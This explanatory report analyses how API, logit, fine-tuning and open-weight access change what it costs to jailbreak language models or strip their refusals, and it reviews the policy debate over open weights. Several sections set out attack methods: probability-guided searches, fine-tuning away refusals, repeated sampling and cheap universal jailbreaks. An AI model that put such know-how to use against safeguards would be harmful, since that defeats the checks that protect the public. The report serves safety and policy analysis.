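# How Model Access Changes What an Attack on an AI Model Costs

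## What an attacker can do at each level of access

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, after which it can answer questions, write software and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks by itself. Most people use these models for ordinary work, but some want help with a weapon, a fraud or a break-in. The companies behind the strongest models try to stop them by training the models to refuse and adding checks around them, but no company has made these defences perfect. The cost of getting past them depends a good deal on how a person reaches the model. Someone typing into a chat window has far less to work with than someone who has the whole model on a disk.

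An access regime is the set of things a provider lets outsiders see, change and do with a model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into which components of the model are on offer, which uses the developer permits and who gets permission. They thought future models might withstand attack far better under some kinds of access than under others. A developer can run several regimes at once. In June 2026, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public while trusted organisations continued to use Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards. Wider permissions for users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked are called trusted access. For everyone else, there are four regimes to compare.

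### From a text box to a download

A chatbot sends the user's text to the provider's servers, where the model runs and returns a reply. An application programming interface, or API, lets software do the same, so a script can send thousands of requests overnight. API access here means only sending text to the model and receiving text back. Security researchers use the term "black-box" access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse what it returns.

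A model works with tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. To write a reply, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary user sees only the chosen tokens. With logit access, the API also returns the scores or probabilities of possible next tokens. The sample code in Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for programmers, prints each chosen token with the logarithm of its probability, followed by the alternatives the model didn't pick. A value of −0.1 means the token had about a 90% chance of being picked, and −4.6 means about 1%.

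These probabilities help an attacker because they show whether a change of wording made a refusal slightly less likely, even though the model still refused. The text alone gives little information, since a hundred refusals in a row look alike. Providers have been withdrawing the feature from newer models. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt asked whether the missing numbers were a bug and was told that the models were working as intended and that the 3.X generation no longer returns them. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a user quoted an error message to the effect that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

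Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, which NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes as the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples, which shifts the weights a little. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, for example. Through a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads the examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy without receiving the weights. But the model's tendency to refuse some requests also depends on its weights, so a customer who can shift them may be able to weaken that tendency. NTIA listed fine-tuning through APIs among the ways to get around the safeguards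 of closed models.

Fine-tuning access is also shrinking at OpenAI. On May 7, 2026, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs, but their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

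With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. NTIA describes three consequences of a release. First, users can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, at a small fraction of the cost of training a new one. Second, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and cannot recall it. The French company Mistral, for example, distributed its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to escape any single party's control. Third, users can run the model on their own machines, which helps a hospital keep its records confidential but also prevents the provider from seeing any misuse. This last point applies somewhat less to very large models, because most people who run them must rent space in a commercial data centre, where legal demands are more effective.

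| Access regime | What the attacker learns from an attempt | What the attacker can change | What the provider can see and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The reply, or the refusal | The input | Every request and reply; can block, ban, repair or withdraw |
| Logit access | The reply, plus how likely other tokens were | The input | The same; can also switch off the probabilities |
| Fine-tuning API | The reply of the retrained copy | The input and, through training data, the weights of a hosted copy | The training data and all later requests; can reject a job or shut the copy down |
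| Open weights | Every number the model computes | The input, the weights and all surrounding software | Nothing, once the download is complete |

The access levels in the table can only partly be ranked from weakest to strongest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses how outsiders can audit AI systems, supports ranking access to text, probabilities and weights in that order. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone who gets the probabilities also gets the text, so each level strictly contains the weaker one. The paper likens black-box access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to inspecting every component as well. Fine-tuning doesn't fit this ranking. A fine-tuning API may allow deep changes to the model while revealing only ordinary replies, whereas logit access reveals more but allows no changes. Experiments are needed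 to determine which helps an attacker more. Kembery and colleagues similarly object to the popular phrase "a spectrum of access" because it suggests that what people can do with a model grows in step with how much of it they can reach.

An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. From text alone, an attacker learns only whether an attempt worked. With probabilities, the attacker can also tell whether it came closer than the last one, and with gradients, which small changes would bring it closer still.

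### Which safeguards survive

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, while classifiers are separate models that screen traffic and block what looks harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research group FAR.AI, recommends screening the user's input, the model's written reasoning and its final output, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Providers also check identities, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after someone finds them, sometimes paying outsiders for reports. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

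Filters and bans exist only where the provider runs the model, so every safeguard in the preceding paragraph can operate under API access and logit access. A fine-tuning API keeps the filters, bans and repairs, but the training data a customer uploads can weaken the model's trained refusals. The provider can also inspect that data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government tests, warns that fine-tuning APIs may bring extra weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

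Once the weights are public, few safeguards still work. The developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but the user decides whether to run it. The downloaded model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply. The developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The safeguard most likely to last is keeping certain knowledge out of the model, because an attacker cannot recover what the model never learned just by disabling a safeguard. The institute saw early evidence that removing certain data works, but was unsure how precise or effective the method would be in practice. An attacker can still try to train the knowledge back in. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it withstands before its safeguards fail or a removed capability returns.

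A provider that hosts its model can still restrict access to it or repair it after release. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government moved to restrict it over a cybersecurity jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, the government lifted the restriction, and by July 1 the model was back in use worldwide, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. If the model's weights had been open, there would have been no way to restrict access or deliver the repair.

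Providers that host their models have these powers but may not use them well. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed models, but about as fast as closed models whose makers had invested less in defence. The type of access limits how well a model can be protected, but its actual protection also depends on the provider's work.

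### What counts as success

Attackers have different goals, so an estimate of the resources an attack needs means little unless the goal is clear. The most common goal is to get a usable answer to a harmful request that the model should have refused. Someone has to judge whether the answer is usable, but many studies record only whether the model complied, so their measurements are weaker than they look. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have followed it. It therefore counts an attack as strong only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

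An attacker may instead want to remove the safeguards by changing the weights until the model stops refusing. An attacker who can only send the model text can't do this. The result also differs, because the changed model keeps answering later requests without any further trick.

The third thing an attacker may want is the model itself. *Structured access* (2022), an early paper arguing for keeping models behind interfaces, notes that users who cannot see a model's inner workings cannot directly modify it or inspect it to recreate it. Extra outputs weaken that protection slightly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that returned probabilities can let people work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that deeper access makes reverse engineering and theft of the weights more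 likely unless the provider takes precautions. Someone who learns a model's dimensions is still far from having its weights. Theft of the full weights would matter most, because it gives the thief the same access as someone with an open-weight model, whatever access the provider had chosen to allow. Where the weights are already public, copying the model takes only a download.

### Putting a price on an attack

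Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. This rate is simple to compute but easy to misread. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that it counts a success after one query the same as a success that used the whole budget. The paper proposes discounting slower successes, but only slightly, so that with the settings in its experiments even the slowest scores 0.8 out of 1. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give a sharper example with two imagined models. One complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth, but both score 100% at a budget of ten attempts.

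An attack cost curve gives a better picture. It plots the chance of success against the attempts, compute, money or expert time the attacker uses. A steep curve means the model gives way quickly, while a curve that rises and then flattens means that more of the same resource stops helping. The curve also shows how much an attacker needs to reach any chosen success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the average computation at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests. If an attack never reaches half, they record the cost as infinite, which means only that it did not get there within their limit of ten attempts.

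A small calculation shows what persistence can do. Say each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 693 attempts and a 95% chance within about 3,000. A safeguard that holds 99.9% of the time is strong against a person typing by hand, but it delays an attacker using a script by perhaps an afternoon, unless the provider notices the first few hundred failures and closes the account. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, while real chances vary between requests.

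Attack costs also divide into a fixed cost, paid once to develop the attack, and a marginal cost for each further use. The distinction is an old one in computer security. In *Schneider on Security*, Schneider (2007) remarks that designing an attack may cost a very different amount from launching it. With language models, the clearest case is the universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in their test set for at least one domain. Finding one may be laborious, but reusing it costs almost nothing, and the finder can share it. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding one by automated random search at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

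Some studies report a single average cost per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average spend per request by the success rate, so an attacker who spends $2 on each request and succeeds with one in five pays $10 per success. Dividing that cost by the cost per success on an undefended model gives the multiple by which a defence raises the price. This average suits an attacker who will accept any success better than one who needs a particular answer, because the request for that answer may be among the four in five that fail.

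Two attacks can rank differently depending on the unit used to compare them. On one model of eight billion parameters, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the attack with the higher success rate after ten attempts needed about twice as much computation as the other to reach a 50% success rate. Differences in expert time can be even larger. The UK AI Security Institute tested two different systems six months apart, and in each test a specialist developed a universal jailbreak. The attacks performed about equally well, so a success rate would hardly distinguish the systems, but one took 10 minutes of the specialist's time and the other took more than 7 hours.

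In a hypothetical example, one attacker pays an expert $3,000 for 20 hours' work on a universal jailbreak, which then succeeds on the first attempt for one cent. Another runs the script that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, also at one cent per attempt, and so pays an average of $10 per answer. The jailbreak needs far fewer attempts, but the script needs no expert time. In dollars, the script is cheaper up to about 300 answers and more expensive after that. If the provider bans any account after 50 suspicious requests, the script uses up about 20 accounts per answer, and its cost then depends mainly on the price of a new account. Someone running open weights at home doesn't have that cost.

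This way of measuring is modeled on the "work factor" of classical security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes it as a comparison between the cost of getting around a mechanism and the resources of the likely attacker. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That may be enough to stop an attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, but an attacker whose access lets a computer try a million guesses a second can run through them all in less than half a second.

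Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why the idea applies only imperfectly to computers. Attackers defeat most protection mechanisms by finding a mistake in the implementation, rather than by working through a list of known length, and how long that takes is very hard to estimate. Most jailbreaks are of this kind. When testers report that an attack took $58 or seven hours, that figure is an upper limit for people with their skills, and the easiest attack may take much less. When testers find no attack, their figures are even weaker evidence. Timm and colleagues publish minimum costs for the models they failed to break, but those minimums hold only for an attacker who searches the way they did.

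## Three views on how access should be limited

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies, but not Anthropic, then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

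The positions in this dispute were several years old. Some researchers and companies think the most capable models should stay on their providers' servers, where someone can watch and intervene. Defenders of open weights reply that such limits add little safety and do a good deal of harm to research, competition and privacy. Others reject the choice between open and closed, and would grant each permission separately as evidence about it comes in. Companies don't always fit into one camp. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both still depend on selling access to closed models.

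### Keeping the strongest models behind an interface

The case for hosting starts from the fact that a file of model weights is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which does something when it runs. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford argued that developers had thought a lot about which information to publish and too little about letting people use the tool without giving them the file.

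Technical know-how is harder to share in part than a medical record, whose holder can disclose some facts and withhold others. Someone who receives know-how either learns too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model but left out the final code that turns its output into text. The release was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

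Structured access lets people use an AI model in controlled ways without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. Laboratories that print DNA to order already do something similar by keeping the machine themselves and screening each order for dangerous sequences.

A provider needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by changing the model or building their own version. Publishing the weights removes the modification and reproduction controls, and the use controls then fail too, because anyone can retrain the model or pass it on to people the provider would have turned away.

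A provider can place many use controls outside the model, where they are easy to change after release. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could just refuse access to people who want diagnoses. With GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI treated keyword extraction as generally safe, prohibited spam and judged social media posts case by case.

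The provider can also limit how often each customer queries the model. With a quota of 100 requests a day, the 693 attempts in the earlier example would take a week, and the provider would have that long to notice them. But an attacker with ten accounts would finish within a day, so the quota helps only if accounts are hard to get.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that open release doesn't distribute that power either. Users can do as they like with the technology, but have no say over what others do with it. Weaker parties also don't necessarily gain most from wide availability, since an employee can't turn an AI surveillance system on the boss. These are good arguments against seeing open release as democratic, but they don't justify leaving the decisions to the companies. Shevlane accepted this, and wanted governments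 or independent bodies to set the rules for access.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied the argument to release policy. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues expected this to change with highly capable models, since anyone who has the weights can disable the safeguards, train in new dangerous abilities and look for weaknesses that would be hard to find without them. Finding a model's flaws takes researchers a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple fix. Even a good fix reaches only the users who install it, and someone exploiting the flaw has a strong incentive not to install it.

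They thought open release had brought large net benefits so far, but that some future models would be too risky to open "at least initially". Those models might become safe to release once society had better defences. Until then, developers could stage releases and give researchers and auditors special access, and governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough. Any risk assessment should also consider what a model could do after fine-tuning.

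In 2023 the authors judged that existing models arguably hadn't reached the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. In cybersecurity, that judgement was soon out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) uses this case to ask whether society would be safer if everyone could download a model with such skills.

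Anthropic is now the company most closely associated with caution about open weights, but its position is milder than some critics suggest. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 27, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open weights without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States, a threat that doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. His second concern is the misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may carry a higher risk of this because developers can hardly monitor them and can't withdraw them. But he wrote that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce that risk, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

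Amodei instead wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would show whether an open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce it. He also wants to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. He doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

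OpenAI's position is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported on July 22 that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Its spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company had not spelled out. Days later, OpenAI signed the letter against restrictions. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reported that by December 1 both companies had publicly called for structured constraints on the most advanced systems.

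Companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain from rules that burden open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to the other side too, since Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models. These interests are a good reason to have outsiders do the testing, but they aren't evidence of how much it costs to misuse a model under each access regime.

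### Marginal risk and the case for open weights

Defenders of open weights usually begin by asking what an attacker could already do without the new model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out this argument in full. It defines the marginal risk of an open release as the amount by which the release raises the risk of deliberate misuse above the level that closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already create. If a model repeats biological facts that anyone can read on Wikipedia, the marginal risk of those answers is close to zero, even if they look alarming.

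The paper sets out six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

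They also applied the framework to two cases, which show that it doesn't automatically favour open weights. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers had used automated tools for years, and defenders could use the same tools. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Developers of closed models could enforce limits on such images, but users of open models could easily get around them.

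The 2024 cybersecurity result depended on two explicit assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in the models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. After Claude Mythos Preview, nobody can take the second assumption for granted. The method is still useful, but the result needs reassessing with current models.

The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. It may add a lot of risk compared with web search, less compared with a hosted model that attackers can jailbreak, and almost nothing compared with another open model of equal ability. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to examine how well the safeguards on hosted models work, instead of assuming that closed release is safer. That is fair, but with hosted models as the comparison, strengthening their safeguards raises the marginal risk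 of releasing an open model's weights, even if the weights haven't changed.

Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 5% over the most dangerous one already available, and regulators accept 5% as small. After 15 releases the risk has more than doubled, and after 50 it is over 11 times the original level, although each increase was acceptable. The report suggests setting a limit on total risk beforehand and checking each release against that as well. It also notes that better defences can keep the marginal risk low while models improve.

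Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A developer can use it to estimate the risks but still has to decide whether to release the model.

A separate argument is that safeguards inside a model can't do much. Two of the paper's authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, made this argument in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the harmful content on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The same applies to disinformation,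 since an attacker can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences, such as email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, to be placed where attackers use the output.

They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. They wrote that information about pathogens is easy to find, that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and that most questions along the way concern ordinary biology. But they allowed that AI might help with the hard parts too. In 2026, Amodei feared that sufficiently capable models would do so. Part of this disagreement is therefore about how capable the models are, which an argument from 2024 can't settle.

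Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that the provider of a closed model can monitor requests and find misuse afterwards, which they considered far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the attack that followed, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. At the time, they saw little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it. If monitoring works, hosting a model has an advantage even when the model's refusals are weak.

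A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objected to their general rule. It argued that some measures make sense inside the model and others around it, and that developers have to work out which belongs where. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. Their phishing example is convincing for tasks that look innocent, but less so for a request for a working exploit against a named system, where much of the harm is visible in the request.

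If limits on access add little security, their drawbacks matter more. Researchers need model weights for many studies of how models work and fail. Filters on closed models can also block legitimate studies, such as simulations of toxic speech. When companies retire old models, other scientists can't repeat the experiments that used them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

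Openness also affects competition and control. Someone who wants to build a product but can't download a model may have to train one or depend on a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices (3.3 million processor hours at $1.80 an hour). A closed provider alone decides what its model may output, while people who hold a model's weights can set different rules. If many products depend on one model, they may all fail together.

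The authors also qualified these benefits. Weights alone don't let researchers trace a model's biases to its training data, and open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry. Even so, an interface can't easily provide all the benefits of open models. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them on the model and return the results. This would help with some studies, but the researchers would still depend on the company they were studying.

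The latest statement of the case for open weights is the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter and counted 235 signatories on August 2. Microsoft later put the number above 270. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses. It adds that closed models are "not inherently safe" either, because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* similarly argues that open-weight models are not inherently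 less secure.

Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control over their own systems, but disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's argument about defenders is more plausible in fields where they can act quickly, for example by repairing a program as soon as a model finds a flaw in it, and weaker where defence takes years. Defenders also don't necessarily need public weights, because a provider could give them trusted access to a hosted model, though they would then need the provider's approval.

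The US government has mostly sided with open weights. In its 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and build the capacity to act, but not restrict open weights for now. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The marginal risk argument doesn't support that exemption, because it requires evidence about each kind of misuse, and the best time to collect that evidence is before an irreversible release.

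### Granting permissions in stages

In 2023, Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, proposed treating release as a gradient, though both camps often speak of it as one decision. The gradient runs from fully closed systems to fully open ones, with staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable models in between. A developer can place the weights, training data and code at different points on it, so it can publish the weights without the data, or keep the weights private and still let outsiders examine much of the rest.

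Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) added in *Beyond Release* that making something available doesn't mean people can use it. They group what people need after a release into resources, technical usability and utility. The co-authors include Rishi Bommasani, who co-led the paper on marginal risk, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, so the approach has attracted people with quite different concerns.

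Running a large model can take substantial resources. In early 2025, users needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors to run a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines. At about $25,000 each, eight processors cost $200,000, not including the servers. The full version raised the cost to at least $300,000. A hosting company charged about $16 per million tokens of output from the same model, so $200,000 would buy 12.5 billion tokens. Buying the hardware therefore makes little sense for someone who wants a few harmful answers. Renting processors costs much less at the start, but the attacker needs an account with a cloud company. Some models with eight billion parameters are small enough to run on a personal computer.

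Usability can matter as much as openness. Solaiman and colleagues note that simple interfaces help people with little technical skill use both open and closed models, including for harm. For instance, people have built deepfake apps on top of image models, and minors have been among both the users and the victims. An attack that takes an expert a day with the raw weights may take anyone a minute once someone has packaged it as an app. The first person bears the fixed cost, and the app lowers the marginal cost for everyone else. Developers who consider only the weights when deciding on a release will miss this drop in marginal cost.

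Kembery and colleagues considered the harm developers could do by allowing too much access or too little. If developers are too permissive, models without safeguards spread around the world, and attackers might even use old, unprotected models to jailbreak newer ones. If developers are too strict, people lose valuable uses and a few companies gain influence over everyone else. Strict limits may also hurt safety research, because researchers would need wide access now if today's models carry little risk and future models carry a lot.

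Their 2024 paper found little evidence about how much difference each permission makes, and proposed a programme to collect it. Within six months, evaluators would test how different kinds of access change a model's harmful capabilities and its resistance to jailbreaks. Within a year, companies would publish the conditions under which they would widen, narrow or refuse access. Later, evaluators would consider interfaces that support more uses but remain reversible, such as fine-tuning APIs. The proposal sensibly puts measurement before general rules. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify what result would justify a particular permission.

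Thinking Machines Lab, which has published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, offered a more definite rule on July 31, 2026. A developer should first ask whether the model is safe, even after its safeguards are removed. It should then ask whether the world is ready, for example whether organisations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. The stages before any release of the weights might include a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. The company followed a version of this rule with Inkling, testing the model's risk against that of existing open models before publishing it.

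Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges a tension in the plan, since defenders learn by working with capable models but every expansion of access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. The stages must also move quickly, because lessons about an old model may be of little use once much stronger ones appear. A model that is too risky today can become less risky as defences improve, so a decision to hold back the weights need not be final.

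But a decision to publish the weights is final, and the earlier stages can't fully prepare for it. A monitored API shows how people attack the model through text, but not what they would do after retraining it on their own machines. The developer has to simulate that itself and hope that its testers are as inventive as the attackers. The rule also binds only the developer that adopts it. If another company publishes an equally capable model, holding back the first one protects very little. Kembery and colleagues also worried that a poor decision in one country can create risks in all the others, and they wanted international bodies to work towards common rules.

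In practice, staged access overlaps with the other positions. Seger and colleagues also recommended gradual release, and thought that society might later be able to open models that were too dangerous to open at first. Amodei wants to use tests to determine whether an open model adds risk, and Kapoor and colleagues want evidence for each type of misuse. The sides differ mainly in what they would do while the evidence is incomplete, which depends partly on how much people value open research or fear concentrated power. Experiments can answer some of the other questions but can't settle those priorities.

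### The factual questions behind the disagreement

The case for hosting a model depends partly on how attackers' success rate grows with repeated attempts. If a patient attacker nearly always succeeds, the model's refusals only give the provider time to respond. The case is much stronger if the success rate levels off well below 100%, because the safeguards then protect some answers even from people who keep trying. It is also much stronger if monitoring reliably stops attackers early.

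**How expensive is a well-defended API to break?** Defenders of open weights are right that keeping weights closed adds little protection if anyone can find a universal jailbreak for a few dollars and share it. The benefit of closed weights depends on whether providers can keep raising the price of an attack, and whether attacks already paid for still work after the provider repairs the model.

Staged access makes sense only if permissions differ enough in risk to deserve separate decisions, so it matters how much token probabilities and other extra outputs save an attacker. If probabilities cut the cost of an attack to a tenth, a provider has good reason to reserve them for trusted users. But if the saving is only a few per cent, withdrawing them takes a useful tool from researchers and does almost nothing for safety.

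**Does a fine-tuning API amount to open weights?** Shevlane thought developers could vet the changes customers wanted to make, and Thinking Machines Lab lists hosted fine-tuning among its possible stages before a full release. Both assume the provider can keep control of the fine-tuned model. If a customer can remove a model's refusals about as cheaply through the API as on a downloaded copy, the remaining difference is that the provider can oversee the hosted copy. That may still matter a lot, but only if the provider does so.

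**Can developers make open weights hard to misuse?** Shevlane's 2022 paper listed methods such as encrypting the weights or making a model stop working properly when someone alters them. A year later, Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to keep people from disabling the safeguards on an open model. Thinking Machines Lab is interested in removing dangerous specialist knowledge while keeping general ability, but calls this an open research question. Amodei also sees promise in new ways of training models in separate parts. High tamper resistance would remove much of the safety case against open weights. But attackers would still have unlimited time and no one watching them, so the protection would have to withstand far more effort than an API safeguard does.

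If attackers can switch freely between models, a harmful task costs them the lowest price among all the models and other tools that can do it. Suppose a task costs $60 on a hosted model and $5 on an open one. If better defenses raise the cost on the hosted model to $5,000, the attacker still pays $5. But if the open model can't do the task, and the next best alternative is an expert who charges $2,000, the same defenses raise the attacker's cost from $60 to $2,000. The value of defending the strongest hosted model depends on how far behind the open models are and whether attackers know which model to use.

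## How attack success grows with repeated attempts

The earlier estimate of 693 attempts for an even chance of success assumed that every request is equally hard, but real requests vary in difficulty. A model might refuse one request almost every time and another only nine times in ten. For a patient attacker, this variation can matter more than the average chance of success.

Repeating the same request is the simplest attack through a plain API. The model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a request at first and answer it on a later attempt. The calculations below assume that attempts are independent and unlimited, which is false when a classifier safeguard blocks the requests or the provider bans the account.

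### Why the hardest requests matter most

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. At *p* = 0.01, this chance halves with every 69 further attempts.

Now let *p* differ between requests. A convenient description is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and gives each value of *p* between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to

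*p*ᵅ⁻¹ (1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹.

The average of *p* is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have a *p* near zero and almost never succeed.

The failure rate across all requests is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over this distribution. Multiplying the weight by (1 − *p*)ᵏ only raises its second exponent by *k*, so the average is a ratio of two integrals of the same kind:

average failure = B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *k*) / Γ(α + β + *k*)].

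B is the integral of the weight over all values of *p*, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. As *k* grows, the last bracket approaches *k*⁻ᵅ, which leaves

average failure ≈ *C* *k*⁻ᵅ, where *C* = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

The failure rate on each request still falls exponentially, but the average across requests falls only as a power of *k*. This is because a request with chance *p* of success per attempt typically takes about 1/*p* attempts, so the requests that have not succeeded after *k* attempts are mostly those with *p* below 1/*k*. Under the Beta distribution, the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to *k*⁻ᵅ.

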